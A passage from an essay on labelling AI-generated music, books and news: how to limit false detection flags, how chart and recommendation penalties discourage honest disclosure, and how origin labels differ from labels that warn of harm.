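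False alarms are the other limit, and a service can reduce the harm by checking fewer songs. Suppose it checked only undeclared songs that had reached a certain number of plays, and that one human-made song in a hundred reached it. With 95,000 human-made songs arriving a day and one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the service would wrongly flag about one song a day instead of 95. A person could review that song, ask the musician for evidence and wait for an answer before the service labelled it. This would miss someone who uploads a million songs that get one play each, but those songs mislead hardly anyone, and checks for fake streams are a better defence against them.

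Susser and colleagues suggest that certainty about individual songs isn't needed for some purposes. A service could combine weak signals across its whole catalogue and publish estimates of how much AI music it carries in each genre. Weak evidence is good enough for an average, and these estimates wouldn't falsely label anyone's song. Regulators and musicians' groups could use them to check whether the number of declarations is plausible. Listeners still couldn't tell from them whether a real person sings the song they are hearing.

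### When a label becomes a penalty

The music organisations announced their two labels on 10 July 2026 as a way to inform fans. DW reports that ARIA uses the same distinction to decide which recordings can enter Australia's charts, starting with the chart dated 31 August. This rule gives artists who were willing to tell fans about an AI vocal a good reason to keep quiet.

Spotify's AI Persona badge has this problem from the start. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reports that artists who apply the badge to themselves lose personalised recommendations by default. With d at 0.5, artists would do better by disclosing only if Spotify's reviewers and investigative tools caught more than 83% of those who don't. To bring that threshold back to one third, L would have to fall from 40 to −50, meaning Spotify would have to take back everything the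 song had earned and charge a penalty of half that amount.

Streaming services have reasons to demote AI music, since it arrives in huge quantities, much of its streaming is fraudulent, and they may not want to promote it. But they can fight fraud by withholding payment for manipulated streams, as Deezer does, without demoting songs because they are labelled as AI. More uploaders would have a reason to disclose AI use if services kept their harshest treatment for those who hide it and left honestly labelled songs in circulation.

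A filter would address the remaining objections better than demoting AI music for everyone. Listeners who don't want AI music could remove it from their own recommendations, and everyone else could hear it with a label. A filter that is on by default, though, would amount to a general demotion.

### Books, images and news

Much of this carries over to fiction. Readers, like listeners, care about who made the work, and a novel with an undisclosed AI author doesn't endanger anybody. According to ProMarket, the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 over concerns that AI had helped write it. The incentive to hide AI use is probably stronger than in music, because the penalty for an AI label on writing persists after people have read the text. That makes d larger, so publishers need either better detection or contracts with heavy penalties for false declarations.

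Labels on news and realistic images often have another purpose, to stop people believing false things. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues that distinguishes process-based labels, which describe how someone made the content, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. The label about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, while a warning of harm was better suited to discouraging them from sharing it. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people took "AI Generated" to describe origin but thought that "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" content was meant to mislead.

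An origin label on factual content can mislead people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) points out that it may reduce trust in accurate AI-written text and raise trust in unlabelled inaccurate text. In the image experiment, people became more sceptical of true claims when the picture beside them carried an AI label. Meta had a milder version of this problem when it labelled real photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools, and it changed its policy after complaints. A news service therefore has a stronger case than a music service for basing labels on the risk of deception rather than on the tool used.

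Most songs contain no factual claim that a disclosure label could protect, but a cloned voice leads listeners to believe that a particular person sang. The lesson from news applies to songs with cloned voices. Jorja Smith's fans needed to know that she wasn't on "I Run", and an "AI vocals" label wouldn't have told them that, because singers can also clone their own voices.
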